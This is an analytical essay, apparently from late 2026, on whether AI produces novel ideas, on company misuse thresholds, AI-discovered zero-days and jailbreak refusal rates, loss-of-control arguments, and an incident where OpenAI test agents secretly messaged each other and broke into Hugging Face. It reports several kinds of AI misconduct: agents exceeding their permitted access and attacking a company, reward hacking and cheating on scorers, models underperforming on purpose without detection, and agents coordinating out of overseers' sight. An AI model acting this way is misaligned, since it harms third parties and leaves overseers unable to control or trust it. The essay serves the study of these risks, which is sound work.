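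It is harder to say whether AI has produced a new concept. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page paper proposing an approach to quantum gravity, after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. The approach would be a conceptual advance if it held up, but IO+ reports very mixed reactions, including a complaint from the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim about problems introduced by AI. In mathematics, Alpöge says that some of Claude's ideas for the Riemann proof surprised him, according to Globes. Those ideas may be clever uses of known methods or something more.

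OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has not met RAND's standard so far, because mathematicians say they have learned very little from it. It may still contain a new idea, since a proof can depend on a new concept but explain it so badly that nobody recognises it. Mathematicians are now trying to work out which parts of these proofs matter. If they find a step that needs a name and then use it to solve other problems, that will be good evidence that a model came up with a new concept. If they can trace every important step to earlier papers, the models will have shown remarkable skill at combining and extending what people knew, a skill that was also enough to explain fission.

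## Misuse: help with known threats and the creation of new ones

Before releasing a model, an AI company has to judge whether someone could use it to kill large numbers of people. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a lower written threshold for help with known threats and a higher one for the creation of new threats. This distinction roughly matches the one between recalling existing knowledge and working out something new. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its best models had passed the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra had passed the higher one for computer security.

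### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic (2026) revised the CB-2 wording in version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect in May 2026.

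OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A capability is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It is Critical if it creates a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model with a High capability, and while it is still developing a model with a Critical one.

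| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: helps people with basic training to make and use a known weapon | CB-2: can replace the rare experts who could develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI, chemical and biological weapons | High: helps novices to create a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory work without people |
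| OpenAI, computer security | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or invents and carries out new attack strategies |

OpenAI still applied its April 2025 framework to Astra in September 2026, although it had already started to rewrite the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

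OpenAI would classify a model that could run all the laboratory work by itself as Critical, even if it produced only a threat that governments already regulate. The weapon wouldn't be new, but nobody with years of training would have to take part, which meets one of the three tests for a qualitatively new risk. OpenAI also requires every risk it tracks to be "net new", meaning that people couldn't have caused the harm with the tools of 2021. An old kind of harm can qualify if AI makes it cheaper to cause or larger, or puts it within reach of people who couldn't have managed it before.

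The companies also differ on how much help with a new weapon is enough to meet their thresholds. OpenAI's model only has to enable an expert to develop one, while Anthropic's has to be able to take the expert's place. If a model made a strong team much more productive but the team still depended on its best scientist, the model might be Critical under OpenAI's rules and below CB-2 under Anthropic's.

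Anthropic's threshold used to be closer to OpenAI's. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks company policies, CB-2 concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" until the May revision. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks like a larger change than that, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing anyone. Two weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet still placed it below CB-2, a judgment that would have been harder to defend under the old wording.

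### Why a new threat is different

Screening lists and vaccine stocks protect mainly against known weapons. Similarly, when a software flaw is known, the software's maker can issue a fix and security programs can scan for attempts to exploit it. A flaw the maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

An example with invented percentages shows how much this preparation could be worth. Suppose a screening list stops 90% of attempts to obtain a known agent, and existing vaccines and treatments prevent 80% of the harm from the rest. The expected harm per attempt is then 0.1 × 0.2, or 2% of what it would be with no preparation. If a new agent got past the list and no existing vaccine or treatment worked against it, each attempt would do 50 times as much expected harm. General measures such as masks and ventilation would reduce the harm from both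 agents.

The usual objection, made by people who expect risk to grow by degrees, is that existing knowledge may already be dangerous enough. Mass harm doesn't require novelty. Smallpox, which nobody designed, killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. With the figures in this example, the objection would succeed if AI led to more than 50 extra attempts with known agents for every attempt with a new one, because the known agents would then be the larger danger. Known threats also came first. In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told an interviewer that the world had not reached the point of creating completely unknown biological threats, and that he worried more about people copying what experts already knew how to do (Fortune, 2025).

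The objection is a good reason to take the lower thresholds seriously, and both companies require safeguards at those levels. But it doesn't make the higher thresholds redundant, because better preparation for known agents may not help against a new one.

### How Anthropic reached its verdicts

Anthropic's verdicts on CB-1 and CB-2 have become less certain as its models have improved. *CB Threat Models*, a digest of the company's assessment, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic evaluated early in 2026, probably crossed CB-1. The model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. *Section 2*, a companion digest, explains that the model did so well on many of the tests that they could no longer measure how capable it was, so the overall verdict involved judgement calls.

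Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The wording "treated as" is cautious, and *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary of the release, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could really use the model to make such weapons. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same two verdicts in July.

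By 1 September Anthropic was more definite about the lower threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It also placed Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, below CB-2.

Anthropic bases these verdicts on evaluations that people run and on automated tests, which are separate for each threshold. Two of the automated tests for CB-2 use harmless design problems. In one, the model has to work out how RNA sequences behave and design new ones. The other is about AAV, a small virus that doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. The model has to predict whether altered versions of the virus's shell will still package properly. Both are sensible tests of novel reasoning, because a model can't pass them just by knowing a lot about existing weapons.

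Even an excellent score on both would not establish that a model is above CB-2. Developing a new weapon takes a long series of different tasks, and CB-2 is about whether a model could replace the expert in all of them. If a model could replace the expert in only nine tasks out of ten, the group would still need an expert for the tenth. Anthropic could therefore be right to place one model below CB-2 and then find that the next one, only slightly better, is above it.

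A model might also do badly in evaluations on purpose. OpenAI admits in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors noticing. Anthropic says its own monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 holding back, but it ran most of that model's evaluations itself and has a commercial interest in the result. Outside groups, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested parts of Anthropic's models' abilities and safeguards.

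Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Mythos and Fable. The verdict matters more for Mythos, which vetted users can get with looser filters, than for Fable, the general release, which has additional filters for biology and computer security. When a filter detected a risky request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled it instead. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1.

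### A trial with novices

CB-1 is a claim about what people could do with a model's help. Hong and colleagues tested something close to this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, some with access to language models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

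These percentages correspond to 4 of the 77 people with models and 5 of the 76 without them. If one more person with models had succeeded, the rates would have been almost identical. With so few successes, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6. Even if the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would probably not have detected it. The trial supports the conclusion that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not show that the models gave no help.

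The low success rate in both groups is more informative than the difference between them. About 94% of the participants failed, even though all of them could look things up. Information alone was not enough, which fits the view that much laboratory skill is practical and hard to write down. A model may be able to reproduce every published protocol but not detect that someone is holding a pipette at the wrong angle.

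The trial conflicts a little with Anthropic's verdict that its 2026 models have reached CB-1. However, the trial tested different models, and it measured people's performance at the bench rather than models' performance on biology questions. The best way to check the verdict would be to repeat the trial with current models and several times as many people. Researchers would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

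Hong and colleagues studied novices following known methods, so they did not test anything like CB-2. The people most likely to develop a new weapon with AI are trained scientists who already have the practical skill. They may be missing only the kind of idea that a model with strong novel reasoning could supply.

### Unknown flaws in software

In computer security, AI systems have already gone from dealing with known threats to finding new ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown software flaws, and it gave the model to companies and organisations that defend critical software through Project Glasswing. On tests of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), Mythos 5 did only modestly better than Mythos Preview, but both did far better than Claude Opus 4.8.

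On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical in any area.

Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model is given known flaws and has to write exploits for them. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's article about the launch, *GPT-6 Astra*.

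The drop from 100% to 39% may partly reflect the same gap between recall and reasoning that researchers found in chess and automata problems. But the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and a score based on only 20 of them is imprecise. A model that could only recall would have scored near zero on the newer flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also discovered two zero-days that were not part of the test and used them to complete an exploit.

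Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined several of them to break out of the browser's protective sandbox and, in the operating system attack, take full control of the machine.

By the standards used for AI discoveries in mathematics, this is strong evidence. The flaws were new, and the check was objective because an exploit either works or doesn't. However, people chose the targets, and OpenAI doesn't describe any type of attack that was new to specialists. In explaining Astra's Critical rating, the company emphasises its ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many systems without step-by-step guidance, not the invention of new attack strategies, which could also have justified the rating.

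Whether this is a qualitatively new risk depends on what we compare it with. Nobody had recorded these flaws, so each one meets the test that the harm was beyond the reach of existing knowledge. But people have been finding zero-days for decades, and Astra increases the number that are found. Organisations already know that their software has undiscovered flaws, and they limit the damage by isolating important systems and keeping backups. Under OpenAI's framework, novel attacks are the most serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce". A model that finds flaws easily makes such attacks less scarce but no easier to predict.

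The rating slowed OpenAI down for weeks. Its framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided that its safeguards were sufficient. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It then continued smaller work under stricter controls, restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

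### Whether defenders get there first

Finding zero-days also helps defenders, who can fix a flaw once they know about it. A program has a limited number of flaws at any one time, so defenders who search first can leave attackers with fewer to find.

Defenders have to be very thorough. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its makers find and fix 90 of them. If an attacker finds 10 of the original 100 at random, the chance that at least one still works is 67%. If the makers fix 99, the chance falls to 10%. Defenders' odds are better than this for two reasons. Attackers who use the same model as the defenders will tend to find the same flaws, which the defenders have already fixed. And many serious attacks need several flaws at once, as Astra's did. If an attack needs three particular flaws, and each has an independent 10% chance of having survived, the chance that all three remain is 1 in 1,000.

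This is the argument for letting defenders use a powerful model before everyone else. OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits also prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own defences. Anthropic instead let every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, while its filters continued to block many other security tasks.

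The limits work only if people can't get around them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used a trick, or jailbreak, to get forbidden help with an attack, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses other safeguards, including classifiers that watch for abuse and stricter refusals for suspicious accounts. Anthropic describes its security filters as extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible".

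OpenAI must also guard against Astra attacking systems that nobody told it to attack, which is a matter of control rather than misuse.

### Whether biology would follow

Computer security came first for much the same reason that mathematics came first among the peaceful discoveries. A program can check an answer in either field almost at once, while most ideas in biology need an experiment.

Software can test ideas much faster than laboratory experiments can. Suppose one idea in a thousand is good. A program that tests one idea a second will find a good one after about 17 minutes on average. The robotic chemistry project that used Gemini 4 Argon ran 384 experiments in about a month. At the same rate of good ideas, that many experiments would have only a 32% chance of including at least one. A system that relies on biological experiments would have to start with much better ideas to make the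 same progress.

There are some reasons to expect biology to catch up. Anthropic says its models already propose novel hypotheses in the life sciences and speed up the development of treatments. Mythos 5.1 leads on most of the company's tests of skills such as protein design. Computer models can predict some properties of a molecule without an experiment, so an AI system could reject most of its bad ideas before any lab work. Robots could then do more of the remaining work. OpenAI evidently takes this possibility seriously, since its Critical level covers a model that does everything itself.

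But predictions are less reliable than experiments. A predictor has the same weakness as the critic in Gwern's program, because a search for the designs it rates highest will also find designs it has overrated. This is less of a problem for properties that scientists have measured many times, such as whether a protein folds, than for those they have little data on. How dangerous a new disease would be to a whole population depends on living bodies and on how people behave, and no quick test covers all of that. A new biological weapon therefore seems considerably less likely than new software attacks in the next few years, though this judgement rests on how slow biological designs are to check, and would change if the predictors became much better.

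If a new biological threat did appear, the slow pace of biological work that makes discoveries harder for attackers would also delay defenders. A software company can often send out a fix within days, but a vaccine for a new disease takes months at best, and producing enough of it takes longer. The risk is therefore still important despite its lower probability.

Researchers could test how close AI is to CB-2 without working on weapons. They could choose harmless problems that only a few specialists can solve, such as designing a protein for medical use, and give them to competent biologists who have never worked on anything similar. Half of the biologists would use the model and half would not, while the specialists would work on the same problems without it. A laboratory would make and test every design. If the biologists with the model matched the specialists on many different problems,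 and those without it did not, the model would be substituting for rare expertise. If the biologists with the model succeeded only on problems where a computer can predict the result, AI's advantage in biology would for now be limited to such problems.

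## Loss of control: whether people can anticipate a system that finds new strategies

An AI system can cause harm without a criminal directing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills, although nobody had told them to attack the company. To prevent such harm, overseers have to anticipate what a system might do. MIRI, the institute where Bensinger worked, has given two reasons to think people will fail at this once AI is good enough at finding new strategies. One concerns whether people can foresee what a system could do, and the other concerns whether its good behaviour will last.

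### Predicting the winner but not the moves

MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the argument about foresight in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He calls a system uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds and so can't say precisely what it can and can't do. A beginner who plays Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would be able to play at least as well by making those moves themselves.

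The beginner can still predict the result, and chess ratings turn this into a number. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, and a draw counts as half a win, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, the Elo formula gives a player with a 400-point rating lead an expected score of 0.91 per game, and a player with an 800-point lead 0.99. The formula uses only the ratings and no information about the moves. By the same reasoning, someone who expects a very capable system to get past its overseers doesn't need to say how.

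The analogy fails because the rules of chess are fixed and both players know them. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so the beginner could list every move the program could make. Nobody can write such a list for a system connected to real computers. Ratings also come from many games under the same rules, whereas no AI system has a long record of contests with its overseers, so the formula has no value for d. In other ways, overseers are better off than the beginner. They can often read the system's reasoning, remove some of its capabilities or shut it down.

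In a small enough domain, even a perfect player can't surprise people. People can play perfect tic-tac-toe, so the best possible program can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky adds that this is true only while the machine can't affect anything outside the game. If it could turn its circuits into a radio and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, its options would include actions in much of the real world.

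He also points out that a system can be unpredictable without being cleverer than people, if it searches among options they seldom consider. His more worrying case, strong uncontainability, is a system that uses facts its overseers don't know, so they wouldn't see why its plan would work even if they saw it in advance. For example, someone in the 11th century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a good way to cool a house.

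Broad knowledge and novel reasoning make a system hard to anticipate in different ways. A model that only recalls known facts could confuse an overseer who knows no chemistry, but a chemist could explain its plan. If the plan depends on something the system worked out for itself, no expert will already know the fact needed to explain it.

### Why good behaviour might not keep up

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI expects some developer eventually to build a system that generalises far beyond its training and masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The system wouldn't need training in its most impressive feats, but the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not carry over. Soares calls this change the "sharp left turn".

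His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors pass on their genes. They evolved hunger and sexual desire, which usually had that effect, but not the aim of passing on their genes. When people became clever enough to understand the connection, they still didn't adopt that aim, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

Soares thinks a system's abilities generalise better than the goals its developers want it to have, because it can learn the same ways of thinking accurately from many different tasks. The rules of arithmetic, for example, work for both apples and money. Nothing similar pushes a system towards the goals its developers want, since accurate thinking helps with almost any goal. Almost any goal also gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve much once it is off. A trained habit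 of accepting shutdown would then conflict with the system's reasoning, and Soares expects the reasoning to override the habit.

He imagines a company that trains its systems in video games to follow instructions, let operators remove them, and leave the landscape intact. The systems also learn to answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy and discovers its mistake only after the left turn.

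*What is the "sharp left turn"?* separates the claim that capabilities will generalise to many domains from the claim that alignment techniques will stop working as this happens. Only the claim about capabilities depends on novel reasoning, because models that mostly recall can't go far beyond their training. The ARC-AGI-3 results make that claim more plausible than it was in 2022, though small games are very different from bioengineering. The results don't support the claim about alignment, because a system could reason well about new problems and still keep the goals its developers gave it.

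Many of the objections concern the analogy with evolution. A commenter on Soares's essay points out that AI training resembles evolution in some ways and differs in others, and that any successful alignment method will exploit a difference. We therefore can't infer from the human example which methods will fail. One difference is that developers can foresee problems and adjust the training. Soares grants that this gives them a better chance than natural selection had, but he doesn't find the current proposals promising.

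The same commenter questions whether a system would become good at pursuing goals, and so at avoiding shutdown, at about the same time as it becomes superhuman at science. Even if both abilities rest on the same principles, one could come much later. Matter and energy are equivalent too, but people learned to produce enormous amounts of energy without learning to create matter by the tonne. If scientific ability comes first, people may have time to use it on the remaining alignment problems.

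Others expect a government or another large body to have a slightly weaker system first, which could stop any single AI from taking control of the future. Soares replies that humans broke sharply with earlier trends among animals, such as how fast and how high they can travel. The exchange ends with his critics' answer that the invention of culture may explain this break, and that an AI that starts out inside our culture would not have the same advantage over us.

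Some people think the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. One reason is that judging a plan is often easier than carrying it out, so a system might recognise a bad plan in a field it has barely begun to master. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much the AI acts on its own and how closely people supervise it. The review ends up mostly pessimistic but suggests some approaches that might work.

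Soares admits that he treats good behaviour before the left turn as only weak evidence against it, which is awkward because people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it's too late. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a left turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers are from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one is from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined the records of about 1,300 agents.

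On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

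Many of the agents' tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

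According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the hidden text without using the required flaw, but they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI's version didn't check the method, so the agents gained nothing from the attack and could have submitted the answers they already had.

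### Whether the conduct was new

Security specialists recognised most of what the agents did. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the victim's timeline of about 17,600 recovered actions, which says the intruder followed a standard pattern once inside. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written before the full reports came out, says "the techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) says the agents found previously unknown flaws, but that such groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

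The way the agents organised themselves was more unusual. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The agents divided up the work, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own test results, because the outcome would be useful to the others. Someone who expected each agent to protect its own score would not have predicted this. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

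Still, people have always divided labour and taken risks for a group, and a model's training text is full of examples. The agents therefore mostly recombined known methods, though they were a new kind of attacker. Their conduct meets one of the three tests for a qualitatively new risk, because no skilled human directed any step. People can evidently lose control of agents that invent nothing radical. Being weak at novel reasoning may make scheming harder for agents like these, but it would not be enough to keep them inside a test environment.

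OpenAI had also seen parts of this behaviour before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system, incidentally erasing the message board, and resumed testing. The people leading the response had not understood what the messages meant. The problem was mainly that OpenAI did not act on information it already had, rather than that it could not imagine what an agent might do.

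OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads models' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this estimate is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a strategy nobody has seen. The company warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

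This fits Yudkowsky's weaker kind of uncontainability better than the strong kind, because nobody had listed the agents' options in advance, but specialists understood the attack once they saw the records. The chess analogy would have misled a forecaster who rated the agents highly into expecting them to get what they wanted. They did get into Hugging Face, but they had misjudged the scorer and ended up no better off. Their aim was also hard to see from outside. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, while the investigators who read their reasoning found that they cared more about the scorer.

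### Whether this was a small left turn

OpenAI's explanation of the secret messages resembles Soares's argument on a small scale, in that a skill generalised without the limits on its use. The company had trained models to work together on shared tasks, and it believes the agents carried this skill over to tests in which they were meant to be isolated.

The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm and paused, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This is consistent with Soares's earlier warning that a model's skill at answering moral questions is a poor guide to how it will behave.

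Other findings fit his argument less well. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness. These measures already exist, but they might not be enough with so many agents. One agent is enough to start a message board, and a hundredfold cut from 700 attackers would leave seven.

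A bigger problem for Soares's reading is that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend. About ten years ago, an OpenAI system learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In 2026, an agent asked to recreate a hidden program broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The agents may therefore have learned bad behaviour in training and applied it elsewhere, rather than losing good behaviour when they met something new. In that case, developers could reduce the problem by correcting the rewards.

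A better test would follow several generations of models. Researchers would remove as many rewards for cheating as they could, then give each model tasks with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Some tasks would resemble its training and others would be quite different. If Soares is right, later models should get better at the unfamiliar tasks but break the rules more often there than on familiar tasks. If alignment generalises further than capabilities, models should follow the rules even on unfamiliar tasks they can't yet do.

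### Using the same ability for safety

Overseers can also use a system that finds unexpected strategies. They could ask it what an agent might try in a particular test or, when they don't understand a plan, have it explain the fact they are missing. OpenAI is already investing in using its models to test its isolation measures against simulated attacks.

AI did much of the work of investigating the July attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says language models helped detect the intrusion by sorting through security signals, and AI agents then helped reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, the commercial models Hugging Face first tried would not process real attack commands, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own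 computers.

Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They say they could not have done a similar investigation in the same time without it. But the model overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, reported differences between two datasets that did not exist, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

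AI can also work on repairing alignment failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes AI systems working on ten target failures. The 28 human researchers worked on only seven of these, so the other three have no human comparison. If the claim in the title holds up, it weakens the case for a sharp left turn, since better reasoning would also speed up alignment work. But somebody had already identified those ten failures. In May, OpenAI's staff encountered an alignment failure and didn't recognize how serious it was. A harder test for automated researchers would be to give them the records from that month and see whether they flagged the failure as serious without being told what to look for.

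## Research automation and the forecasts that depend on it

AI systems that can repair alignment failures may also be able to do the research that makes AI more capable. If companies could automate all of that research, each generation of models would help build the next, and AI's knowledge and reasoning might both improve much faster than before. Most forecasts of extremely capable AI within a few years depend on such automation. Models already write much of the code at leading AI companies, so forecasters disagree less about coding than about whether models will soon have what AI researchers call research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing.

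### AlphaGo and the knowledge production loop

DeepMind's Go programs are the clearest example of a knowledge production loop, in which a system builds on its own findings. The steps below come from both AlphaGo and its successors, because DeepMind joined the steps into a full cycle only in the later versions.

1. DeepMind trains a policy network, which proposes moves without looking ahead, on games between strong human players. A value network estimates who is winning.
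2. A search procedure plays out the proposed moves and the likely replies, and it often finds a better move than the policy network's first choice.
3. The program plays a great many games against itself, and the rules of Go determine who won each one.
4. DeepMind retrains both networks on these games. The policy network learns to propose immediately what the search had to work out, so the next round of search starts from better proposals.

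For example, the policy network might give an unusual move only a 2% chance of being the best, while the search finds that it wins. After retraining, the network might give that move 60%. What fluid intelligence worked out is now stored in the network as knowledge, and the search can spend its time on the moves that follow.

This works because a game takes very little computation to play and always has a clear winner. In early 2025, developers had only part of such a loop for language models. They had a model write several answers, asked people or another model to rank them, and trained on the rankings. They also trained models on chains of thought that had led to correct answers. But hardly any of this output was new to humanity. Most questions have no quick and exact check, and there are far more possible ideas than there are moves in Go.

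By late 2026, AI had come closer to completing the loop in mathematics and software. It has produced new proofs and found previously unknown software flaws, which a developer can use to train its next model. The cycle is still slow because a model's weights stay fixed until the next training run, and in biology each round also has to wait for experiments.

### A loop that improves the reasoning itself

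AlphaGo never rewrote its own search procedure, however many games it played, so DeepMind's researchers had to do that. In a second kind of loop, AI also does the researchers' job, and its discoveries include better ways to train models or have them reason, so the system gains fluid intelligence as well as knowledge. Cotton-Barratt, who described both loops, expects a system to go through the knowledge loop many times before it finds such an improvement. If today's models do rely mostly on recall, AI could also help find the learning method they lack through this second loop.

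*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several small versions that already exist. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a collection of coding agents that modify their own code. It keeps the versions that do better on programming tests, although parts of its search procedure never change. Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has an agent repeatedly edit the training code of a small language model and test each change. In both cases, a person had already chosen which score the agents should improve.

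People call the larger version recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. In a note published by METR (2026), two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found that some people use the term for any feedback from better models to further improvements. Others use it only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential, or when AI improves itself without people. The economists prefer to ask how strong the feedback is.

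A simple sum shows why the strength matters. If one improvement to a model leads to another that is r times as large, which leads to another r times as large again, the total is:

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, the total is twice the original improvement, and when r is 0.9, it is ten times as large. When r is 1 or more, each improvement leads to another at least as large, and this continues until something else runs out. Nobody knows what r is for AI research. According to the note, the most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could end an acceleration early, but the economists don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

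### Why judgement sets the pace

AI research includes engineering, such as writing code and running experiments, and judgement, such as choosing a question and deciding what the results mean. If engineering takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, and nothing else changes, research as a whole speeds up by:

speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If engineering takes 60% of a research project's time and judgement takes the rest, making engineering ten times faster cuts a 100-day project to 40 + 6 = 46 days, so research runs about 2.2 times faster. Judgement then takes 87% of the time. A further tenfold gain in engineering would raise the overall speedup only to 2.5, while doubling the speed of judgement instead would raise it to 3.8, and making judgement ten times faster would raise it to 10.

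| Engineering | Everything else | Research as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | No change | 2.2 times faster |
| 100 times faster | No change | 2.5 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 3.8 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 10 times faster |

On the forum LessWrong, Thomas Kwa of METR has made a similar argument about Anthropic's programmers. If the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. One reader calculated that output can at most double if that other work takes half the time.

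The 60% is an assumption, and the formula represents research as a fixed series of steps. In practice, when engineering takes little effort, it can replace some judgement. A team that can't tell which of ten ideas is best can try all ten if it has enough computing power. This works better for small changes that a quick experiment can test than for large ones that need a full training run.

The formula also ignores the quality of researchers' judgement. A researcher with better taste in experiments makes more progress without working any faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that the best researchers' taste makes progress about four times as fast as a median researcher's. If AI made engineering ten times faster and also raised a median team's taste to the level of the best, progress would be nearly nine times faster (2.2 from faster engineering × 4 from better taste). Improving taste could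 therefore matter as much as speeding up all the remaining work.

### Agents on open-ended projects

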